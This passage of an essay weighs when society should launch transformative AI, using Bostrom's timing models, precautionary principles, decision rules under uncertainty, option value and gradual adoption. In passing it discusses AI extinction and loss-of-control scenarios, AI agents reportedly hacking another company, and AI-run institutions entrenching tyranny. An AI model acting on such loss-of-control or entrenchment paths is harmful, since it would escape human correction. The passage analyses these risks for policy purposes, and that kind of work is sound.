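A simple version of the problem shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop the AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk but preserves the gains so far. One more year adds a tenth to everyone's consumption from then on, but loses a hundredth of the value of all later life. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose that ratio is six today. With η = 1, it reaches ten when people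 are 55 times as rich, so society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With η = 2, it reaches ten when people are only 57% richer, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates. This is one reason Bostrom's thresholds are so high. For someone who already has plenty, extra years of life may be worth much more than extra possessions.

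The same reasoning applies to how much to spend on safety. Hall and Jones argued in 2007 that richer societies should spend a larger share of their income on health, because extra consumption loses value faster than extra life does. Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) argues that it can even be best to restrain growth or redirect invention towards saving lives.

If each of a person's 40 remaining years is worth six years' consumption, her life is worth 240 years' consumption. Cutting extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth about a quarter of a year's consumption to each living person, even if future people count for nothing.

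Spending on safety could also reduce the conflict over when to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety work removed 50% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%, it would be best for living people to launch once the risk fell to 3.4% instead of 18.6%. Future people would be much safer, and living people would wait only 2.6 years if the risk started at 20%. But nobody knows how much extra money would speed up the research.

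### Killing 97% to extend the lives of the rest

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom's simplest model would also justify a massacre. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to be read as the share of humanity that dies at launch. If killing 97% of people gave the other 3% 1,400 more years each, average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the killing, so the model would justify it.

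Bostrom replies that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what it leaves out. He also says that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. People who care about equality may object that such killing gives a few people very long lives and kills the rest.

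The reply about acceptability is reasonable, although his own table headings call these figures "acceptable AI-risk". The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because a company that launches a system knowing that it may kill everyone is itself imposing the risk.

The commenter adds that the problem remains in the models that favor longer waits. With a 50% initial risk and safety progress of 5% a year, the best launch date in the basic timing model comes when there is a 32% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who gives even a little weight to future people should think that gamble worse than killing 32% of people for certain, which most people would regard as monstrous, because the survivors of a massacre could still have descendants. The comparison shows that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a risky launch, though it does not prove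 that every such launch is wrong.

### Häggström and the missing consent

A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, and the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

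Bostrom replied to a similar complaint online that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options, and that the analysis does not settle who ought to decide about AI. That is true, but the comparison with surgery still fails because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas people who vote against launching superintelligence face the same danger as those who vote for it if it goes ahead. A majority vote would be much fairer than a decision by a few companies, but the minority would not have consented, and neither young children nor future people could take part.

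Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause". Bostrom can tell anyone shocked by the advice that it is just what follows from counting only existing people. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish that calculation now and leaving the one about future generations for later.

Bostrom does not think the person-affecting stance is correct all things considered. He compares it to one group in a "moral parliament", in which moral views have influence in proportion to how plausible they are, and says complicated ethical questions may have to be studied one part at a time.

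Philosophers often use this method, and it is legitimate. But in his conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without limiting the claim to people alive today. The analogy fails for future people. If all goes well, they will be born into a world with superintelligence under either policy, so launching early brings them little except extra danger.

### Giving future people some weight

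One critic in the online discussion applies Bostrom's model to an earlier generation. Suppose that in 1900 someone had offered humanity a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. People with 40 years left would have had an expected 70 years if they accepted, so under the model they should have taken the offer. If they had, we would almost certainly not exist. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing can accept this result, but most of us would be appalled to learn that our great-grandparents had taken the gamble.

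Bostrom replies that real governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to treating all possible people equally. They spend far more on present comforts than on storing nuclear waste, and leave large debts to their successors. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a straightforward question did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. The critic answers that almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. These claims are compatible, since people can care about humanity's survival without giving it overwhelming importance, and governments can neglect duties they really have.

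Even modest concern for future people greatly lengthens the recommended wait. A commenter reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from nearly 19% to about 6%.

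The average sacrifice looks small, but people would not share it equally. In the model, about a quarter of those now alive would die during the 11 years, compared with fewer than 2% during the eight months. At today's death rates, the share dying over the 11 years would be closer to a tenth. Most of those who died would be old or ill, and they would lose their whole chance of a longer life, while many of the young would have a better chance of surviving. If governments choose to wait for the sake of future people, they have a strong reason to spend more on treating the diseases that will kill people in the meantime.

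## Precaution when probabilities cannot be trusted

Bostrom's and Binder's rules for choosing a launch date both require an estimate of how dangerous AI is. In one of Bostrom's basic cases, living people should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, but more than nine years if it starts at 50%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Many people think governments should take precautions despite this uncertainty, an idea philosophers and lawyers call the precautionary principle.

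According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the precautionary principle is appealing partly because officials have ignored warnings in the past. In a standard example, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

### A weak version and a strong one

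The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 United Nations *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A state can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or would not work.

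In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread Statement. They called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that a new model was safe before releasing it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) takes this approach to AGI, arguing that developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, though it does not call for a ban.

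The Rio Declaration's statement of the precautionary principle covers only the environment. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle has since become a general principle of international law that applies to any existential risk. They think that it and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. A duty based on the right to life extends to people not yet conceived only if such people have rights.

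The weak version matters in practice, even if critics call it trivial because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions. Governments sometimes set risks aside because they are remote or hard to assess. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Under Hurry, where the danger comes in ten years, the assessment would leave out extinction from AI for the first eight. A government that prepared only for the risks in its assessment would violate the spirit of even the weak version.

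### Why the strong version rules out everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy smoke alarms. But in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because in the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment.

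A government that followed the strong version could not choose Hurry, Wait or a permanent ban. Hurry carries a 10% risk of extinction. Wait carries a 5% risk and delays AI by another ten years. About 62 million people die every year, so if AI could prevent just 1% of those deaths, more than 6 million people would die during the delay whom AI could have saved. A permanent ban would avoid these extinction risks but give up the cures forever.

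Sunstein gives a psychological explanation for why the principle nevertheless seems helpful. People mind losses more than missing out on equal gains. They fear new dangers more than familiar ones, tend to think of nature as benign, and often overlook the side effects of a precaution. A death caused by a rogue AI would be horrifying in a new way, while a death from a cancer that AI might have cured looks like ordinary bad luck. These biases do not show that people worry too much about AI, since an engineer who sees the benefits of her company's product every day may be biased in the other direction.

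According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. For instance, extinction is much worse than 6 million deaths.

Some defenders also want to ignore dangers for which there is too little evidence. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel finds this inadequate because the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that a precaution is harmful meets the same standard. That could easily happen with AI, since the evidence that a delay would cause deaths may be as good as the evidence that AI would cause extinction.

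Steel also rejects the reply that governments have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to do good. Regulation is a government action, so any harm it causes is harm the government has done. On this reasoning, a government that banned AI could not dismiss the resulting deaths as a failure to help.

### Choosing the best worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option would bring a benefit of either 7 or 6, and another either 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first option even if the second were 99% likely to bring 15.

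Gardiner therefore limits the maximin rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable way to judge the probabilities, and they must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. He thinks buying insurance is an everyday example.

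AI meets these conditions only in part. Forecasts of AI progress have a modest track record, so governments know something about when transformative AI might arrive. They know much less about the chance that it would cause extinction, because there are no past cases to count. The lack of reliable probabilities is therefore a stronger reason for caution about extinction than about the arrival date.

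People differ in how much they care about gains above the minimum. A healthy 30-year-old with a comfortable life may not mind much whether AI arrives in ten years or twenty, but a cancer patient's life may depend on it. People born after both dates come closest to meeting the condition of caring little about such gains, since they benefit little from an earlier arrival.

The requirement that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable minimum is the hardest to meet. Extinction is the worst outcome under both Hurry and Wait, so maximin ranks the two policies equally, even though Wait halves the risk. A permanent ban would not guarantee survival either, since humanity could still die out in some other way. Maximin is more useful for smaller decisions, such as whether a hospital should keep enough trained staff to work without AI. If the AI failed, the hospital could cope only if it had those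 staff, and keeping them would cost only some money.

People disagree about whether the threat is realistic. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds scenarios where people lose control of AI only weakly plausible. It still concludes that governance cannot rest on probabilities alone and that officials should keep monitoring the capabilities that would make such scenarios possible. Weak plausibility is a good enough reason for monitoring, which takes few resources, but a much less convincing one for a ten-year delay.

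The disasters considered under each policy must also meet the same standard of realism. Someone can always imagine a plague during the delay that only superintelligence could have stopped. If every imaginable disaster counts, we cannot use maximin to choose between the policies.

Steel objects that when Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is easy and most other rules would lead to the same choice. Nobody needs a principle to justify avoiding a catastrophe when it means giving up almost nothing. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution. Gardiner's conditions are still a useful checklist because they help show where people disagree. Two people who agree that extinction would be unacceptable may disagree about delaying AI because one is ill and the other is not.

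### Matching the precaution to the threat

Steel leaves three parts of the precautionary principle open: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. One version that fills them in is, "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible." The precaution must also be proportionate, so that more plausible and more severe threats justify stronger measures.

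Steel defines proportionality by two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution does not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

A government that follows the rule "If an activity could plausibly kill millions of people, avoid it" would have to delay AI. But the delay could also kill millions by postponing cures, so the rule forbids that too and fails the consistency test. If the government raises the threshold from millions of deaths to human extinction, a delay agreed by all the leading countries could pass. A delay by one country might still fail, because a less careful rival could build the same technology first. A military strike on the rival's data centres would be even harder to justify, since it could start a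 nuclear war.

The efficiency test could then rule out a long delay that passed the consistency test. If two years of outside testing would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, governments should prefer the testing to ten years of waiting.

These tests avoid paralysis only because the threshold was raised from millions of deaths to extinction. A government needs a reason for that change other than wanting to justify a delay. Even if only living people count, 8 billion deaths are far worse than 6 million, and anyone who also counts future people can add the loss of later generations. But the choice of threshold is still a moral judgement. According to a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel does not make clear what counts as "catastrophic". Steel applies the word to climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people,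 but not to a carbon tax that would cost 1–3.5% of world output by 2050. Six million preventable deaths are harder to classify than either of these examples.

The same review objects that Steel's approach could count a danger two or three times, because he wants caution in scientific research as well as in regulation. Suppose the evidence about an AI system points to a 5% risk. A cautious evaluator reports 10%, and a cautious regulator doubles that to 20%. The final figure is four times the original, although nobody chose a margin that large. It would be better to report the 5% and add any safety margin once, in public.

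### Preparing for an unknown date

Uncertainty about the arrival date raises the question of when to start preparing for AI, which is easier to answer than whether to launch it. Preparations might include training inspectors, protecting power grids and planning for mass unemployment. The table gives illustrative losses, including the cost of preparing.

| Policy | Early arrival | Late arrival | No arrival |
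|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Prepare later | 90 | 20 | 5 |
| Ignore | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under maximin, the government should prepare now, because its largest possible loss is then 40, compared with 90 if it prepares later and 100 if it ignores AI.

Another rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If AI arrives late, for example, preparing later loses 20 and preparing now loses 30, so preparing now has a regret of 10. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

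| Policy | Regret if early | Regret if late | Regret if never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare later | 50 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Ignore | 60 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Minimax regret also favours preparing now. A third approach is to minimise the expected loss, which does require probabilities. Let the chance of no arrival be 20% and the chance of early arrival be p, so that the chance of late arrival is 0.8 − p. The expected losses are

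Prepare now: 40p + 30(0.8 − p) + 10 × 0.2 = 26 + 10p

Prepare later: 90p + 20(0.8 − p) + 5 × 0.2 = 17 + 70p

Ignore: 100 × 0.8 = 80.

Preparing now is best if p is above 9/60, or 15%. This threshold changes little with the chance that AI never arrives, from 17% if arrival is certain to 12.5% if there is a 50% chance that it never will. The definition of "early" matters more. On Ord's forecast, AI has about a 50% chance of arriving by 2038 but only a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so the government should prepare now if the preparations take a decade but not if they take three years.

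Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose AI might also arrive early and overwhelm every preparation, with a loss of 110 if the government prepares now, 105 if it plans to prepare later, and 100 if it ignores AI. Ignoring AI is then the maximin choice, because it has the smallest worst loss. Preparing now is still the minimax regret choice, because its largest regret is still 10.

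The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a similar example about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it might also be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. The worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it.

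Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, which gives some weight to missed opportunities. Minimax regret seems more sensible for AI preparations. Maximin can count against buying a smoke alarm, because the house might burn down anyway and the money would be wasted, but few people would refuse to buy one for that reason.

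Minimax regret has its own flaw, however, because adding an option nobody should choose can change the result. Suppose a policy of racing ahead would lose 200 if AI arrives early, gain 40 if it arrives late and have no effect otherwise. Adding this policy to the original table makes the largest regrets 70 for preparing now, 60 for preparing later, 140 for ignoring AI and 160 for racing. The rule now favours preparing later, even though it ranks the added policy last.

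Governments can sometimes avoid choosing between these rules. Chisholm and Clarke recommend measures that also serve another purpose, such as climate policies that reduce local pollution. Suppose preparing now would bring 10 points of benefit whatever happened, perhaps by protecting power grids from ordinary cyberattacks. Its losses in the original table would fall to 30, 20 and 0. Preparing now would be at least as good as either alternative in every case, so the government could choose it without estimating probabilities.

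### Using a range instead of a single number

A forecaster who cannot honestly give one probability may still be able to give a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. For example, she might put the chance of early arrival somewhere between 5% and 50%. If the chance of no arrival is 20%, the expected losses in the original table are:

| Policy | If early arrival has a 5% chance | If early arrival has a 50% chance |
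|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 26.5 | 31 |
| Prepare later | 20.5 | 52 |
| Ignore | 80 | 80 |

Ignoring AI is the worst policy across the whole range of probabilities, so the government can reject it without settling on one probability. The choice between preparing now and preparing later depends on which decision rule the government uses. Under a permissive rule called maximality, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every point in the range, so the government may choose either. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the lower worst expected loss, which is preparing now, at 31 compared with 52 for preparing later. If better evidence narrowed the range to 20–50%, the government would prepare now under both rules.

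Starting a range of probabilities at 5% rather than 3% is as hard to justify as choosing a single figure. And if the range is wide enough, the permissive rule allows almost anything.

### Cluelessness about the far future

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea what most of our actions will eventually lead to. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Nearly everything we do may have similarly large, unforeseeable effects, because it changes who is born. If acts are right or wrong because of all their consequences, Lenman argues, we are clueless about which ones are right.

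A natural reply is that such possibilities cancel out, since as far as the bandit knew, killing the woman was just as likely to lead to a tyrant as sparing her. In 2016, Greaves accepted this reply for such cases, but said it fails when there are specific reasons on both sides and we do not know how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Giving out mosquito nets, for example, saves children's lives but also affects population size, which could be good or bad for later generations.

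Mogensen (2021) represents such ignorance with imprecise probabilities and applies the permissive rule to a choice between two charities, one that gives out mosquito nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Most people who try to do as much good as possible think the nets are far better. But once long-run effects count, the nets may not be better under every probability assignment in the range, so it would be permissible to give to either charity.

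A delay to AI in one country is a clear case of complex cluelessness. It would allow more time for safety research, but a less careful rival might take the lead. Suppose the delay could have any effect from lowering the risk of extinction by five percentage points to raising it by two. If the future is worth V, the delay is worth somewhere between +0.05V and −0.02V. A larger V increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, but doesn't help us tell which is closer to the truth. Cluelessness is therefore most troubling for strong longtermists, who give the far future the most weight.

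Even if we are clueless about most of the long-run effects of our actions, we may still owe something to people in the far future. A man who buries a bomb under the site of a future school also causes countless effects he cannot foresee, but there is no reason to think they will make up for the explosion. If he owes it to the pupils not to kill them, he can't excuse himself by saying that one of their descendants might have become a tyrant. Cluelessness is a fairly weak objection to duties not to cause foreseeable harm, such as a leak of nuclear waste, and a much stronger objection to duties that depend on a long chain of speculative effects, such as a supposed duty to slow AI in one country for the sake of people a million years from now.

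The duty to prevent extinction depends only partly on uncertain judgments. Extinction would certainly be terrible for the people it killed, but its effect on the total value of the future is harder to judge, because that future might contain great suffering.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a strict duty not to cause harm has a similar problem. Someone who drives to the shops delays other people, changes which children they have, and so causes the births of some people who will later kill others. If she must never cause harm, she should do as little as possible, which is much like the paralysis Sunstein describes. One answer is that her duty covers only harms she has some reason to expect. She has no reason to think the trip will cause more killings than staying at home, whereas the man with the bomb has every reason to expect deaths.

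### False precision and the choice not to estimate

Some critics object to using numbers at all. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but accuses longtermists of false precision. It argues that multiplying even a 1% chance by a vast number of future lives makes every present concern look trivial, although the 1% is only somebody's opinion. It also thinks the method is less neutral than it looks, because human dignity and justice are hard to express in numbers and so are left out.

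Loi and colleagues' complaint about opinions needs qualification. They say that expected utility theory ideally uses objective probabilities, such as the frequencies of coin flips, but a standard version, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, uses personal judgements. Doctors and judges also have to rely on such judgements in cases unlike any they have seen.

The complaint about precision is fair, but it does not by itself refute the longtermist argument. Suppose a safety project has a 1% chance of securing 100 trillion future lives, or a trillion lives in expectation. If the chance could be anything from 0.001% to 5%, the expected number ranges from a billion to 5 trillion. A single figure would hide this range, but even a billion lives is far more than most projects could save today. The argument is much weaker if the project might do nothing or make extinction more likely,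 as in cases of cluelessness.

Loi and colleagues' worry about rights is harder to answer by adjusting the numbers. If rights limit what governments may do, a government cannot justify torture by saying that it slightly reduces the risk of extinction. But the worry does not count against the table's case for preparing for early arrival, which does not depend on multiplying anything by trillions of lives. Some preparations would also address harms that already concern Loi and colleagues. They describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries stop cooperating, and nobody deals with existential threats. Stronger courts could help break this chain whether or not transformative AI arrives.

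The philosopher Seth Lazar is more sympathetic to thinking about future AI, but wants to limit how far ahead we look. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he defends "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems early enough to influence its design. For example, researchers who warned that machine learning could discriminate against minorities helped reduce the harm it did. But Lazar thinks this approach generally works badly beyond the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds we can understand from what we know about present technology and institutions.

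Lazar suspects that transformative AI is within the horizon, because he thinks it may arrive within a decade, resemble current systems and come from the same companies. He recommends identifying particular hazards and preparing procedures that people can adapt later, rather than predicting how everything will turn out. If transformative AI arrives in 2070 instead, the systems and the world may be very different. We are therefore best able to prepare for early arrival, and in the table that is also when preparing now saves the most compared with preparing later.

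A government that does nothing because nobody can give it a reliable probability has still chosen a policy, which is to ignore AI. In the original table, that policy has the lowest expected loss only if the chance that transformative AI never arrives is above about 86%. The government need not believe the chance is that high, since it may reject minimising expected loss. But maximin and minimax regret also count against ignoring AI, so it would need some other reason to do so. Loi and colleagues can accept this argument, because they want stronger protection of rights and oversight of companies, not inaction.

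### Lessons from climate policy

Governments have made climate policy for decades without knowing exactly how bad the damage will be. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, Wiener and Rowell (2025) look to that experience for lessons about AI. In 2002, Wiener had criticised the precautionary principle for neglecting the range of risks at stake. For example, a government that closes nuclear power stations to prevent accidents may end up burning more coal. Bostrom similarly worries that a pause could drive AI research into military programmes.

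International cooperation on the atmosphere has also worked better for some problems than others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to a clear scientific consensus, substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and financial help for poorer countries. Governments could offer similar help by sharing AI's benefits with countries that accept safety rules. The other two conditions are harder to meet, because experts disagree widely about the risk from AI and there is no obvious substitute for a system that can do nearly everything.

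Philosophers have also defended climate precautions without relying on probabilities. Catriona McKinnon compares the worst result of acting, wasted money, with the worst result of not acting, a planet where people can barely survive. She argues that justice requires us to avoid the second, because we may not impose on later generations conditions that we could not accept ourselves and that would make justice impossible. Her argument applies very well to a permanent AI tyranny, but less directly to extinction, which leaves nobody to live under the conditions.

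Simon Caney adds that cutting emissions need not violate anyone's human rights if rich people pay for it, whereas failing to cut them might violate the rights of many. The same is true of safety research and outside testing, if AI companies pay for them and the worst result is wasted money. It is not clearly true of a ten-year delay, because some patients would die who might otherwise have lived. Caney's argument therefore supports research and testing much more strongly than it supports Wait.

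## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting to learn

A government that floods a wild valley to build a dam cannot get the valley back if people later decide they would rather have kept it. If it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the dam next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used this difference to argue that it can be better to postpone an irreversible step even when the step looks worthwhile. Their argument does not depend on a precautionary principle or on risk aversion.

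Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Once people have copies, nobody can recall them. The model has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case publishing it brings the world a benefit of 100, including 10 in the first year. It has a 20% chance of helping terrorists, in which case publishing it causes a harm of 200.

| Policy | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
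|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish | 90 | −200 | 32 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 90 | 0 | 72 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so a company that saw the choice as now or never would go ahead. But if a year of study would reveal whether publishing would do harm, waiting has an expected value of 72. Waiting gives up 8 in expected benefits (80% of 10) and avoids 40 in expected harm (20% of 200). Economists call that 40 the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

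The result depends on the step being irreversible. If the company could withdraw the model after a year, limiting the harm to 20, publishing now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, and waiting would be a mistake.

### When waiting pays

Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings new information, though that information need not be reliable. If a year of study has a probability c of detecting a dangerous model, waiting is worth 32 + 40c, which is more than 40 when c is above 20%. If the study also wrongly flagged one in ten safe models as dangerous, it would need to detect at least 38% of dangerous ones for waiting to be worthwhile.

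The company also has to act on what it learns. Suppose the study exposes half of all dangerous models, but the company ignores two out of three warnings. It then stops only one in six dangerous models, and would have done better to publish immediately.

Finally, waiting must not close off other options. Suppose a careless rival is working on a similar model that has a 40% chance of being dangerous, so that its release has an expected value of −20, and the rival would give up if the company published first. Waiting is then better only if the rival has less than about a 35% chance of publishing first.

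These conditions apply to Wait as well. Suppose the 10% risk under Hurry is the chance that the AI's design has a fatal flaw. Wait lowers the risk to 5% if ten years of study expose half of the fatal flaws and governments heed every warning. If they heed only half of the warnings, the risk is 7.5%. If nobody learns anything, the risk is still 10%, only ten years later.

### Adopting AI one industry at a time

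Society can also delay a new technology in some industries while adopting it in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster through misuse. At first nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it less likely. If it does come, industries that rely on the new technology suffer, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

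Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt AI gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is prone to disaster, and that if it is, disaster strikes at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that AI is disaster-prone has fallen to 27%. An industry that gains 1 a year from AI should adopt it once the expected yearly damage is below 1. An industry that would lose 10 in a disaster should adopt AI immediately, because its expected damage is 0.5 a year. One that would lose 30 should wait seven years, and one that would lose 100 should wait 22.

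They also conclude that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because an industry that cannot switch back suffers damage that keeps growing. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the harm. A uniform rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their tentative recommendation as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular industries.

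The model fits accidents that people survive, since an AI disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it. Ten years without an accident would also be much less reassuring if AI became far more capable during that time.

### When use produces the knowledge

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar assumption about AI. But nobody can learn how well an AI runs a hospital without using the AI.

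The economist Joshua Gans reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 by assuming that regulators learn about harms from watching AI in use. Faster adoption then reveals the harms sooner, and the case for adopting quickly is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. In separate work on regulation, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That is a sensible way to deal with faulty medical software, but it would not work for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

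The company in the example could also learn without publishing its model, by letting a few customers use it on the company's own computers for a year. Suppose this trial reveals whether the model is safe, and that it brings a benefit of 1 if the model is safe and does 5 of harm if it is dangerous. The trial's expected value is then 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 5 = 71.8, almost as high as that of learning the truth by waiting. But if even a small trial of a dangerous model did the full 200 of harm, the expected value would drop to 32.8, and publishing immediately would be better.

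A great deal therefore depends on whether small trials of AI can do only small harm. This is mostly true of chatbots but less clear for agents that act on their own. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology that nobody can scale back, and it is more eager than society to expand. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Of the policies they consider, this one gives the best worst-case result, and it is the only such policy that the regulator would always have reason to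 stick to. Society also benefits if the company chooses to go slower than the limit, because a company that eager to expand would hold back only for a good reason.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think that a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They published this version of their paper in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

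Learning from use has another drawback, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they understand them, they depend on the technology too much to change it easily. Because of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends careful trial and error that also keeps undesirable features from becoming embedded in society.

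### What would bind future people permanently

Extinction is the clearest irreversible outcome, since it leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. An entrenched regime can also be irreversible, because people might understand the mistake but be unable to correct it.

Tyrannies have ended in the past because rulers died, soldiers refused orders, or foreign armies invaded. AI could remove all of these weaknesses. AI police might never refuse orders, AI officials could pursue a ruler's aims long after the ruler's death, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that institutions run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, because digital copies of those goals need not change over time. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01%,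 the chance of lasting a century would rise to 99%.

Fixed values could be worse still, because people might never notice that anything was wrong. If the rulers of 1800 had been able to build AIs to teach and enforce their morality forever, slavery might still be legal and women might still be unable to vote. We probably have moral blind spots too, which is a reason not to build today's values permanently into AI systems that will govern or educate later generations.

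Some choices are worth closing off, such as bringing back slavery, even if we generally want to leave options open for future generations. A world with no constraints is also vulnerable to whoever seizes power first. Constitutions offer a compromise by protecting basic rights and making change slow while still allowing later generations to amend them. Our duty to future people is then to preserve their ability to correct our mistakes, which sometimes means limiting what any one group of them can do.

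### Can delay do lasting damage?

Waiting for transformative AI can irreversibly harm living people, because a treatment that comes too late can't help them. People born after AI arrives, whether we hurry or wait, lose much less from the delay. The irreversible harms of waiting therefore fall mainly on people alive today, while those of hurrying also fall heavily on later generations.

Delay could still harm future people if it allowed a worse government to build transformative AI first and keep power permanently. Enforcing the delay could also harm them, because an agency able to inspect every large data centre and halt any research it disliked would be useful to a tyrant.

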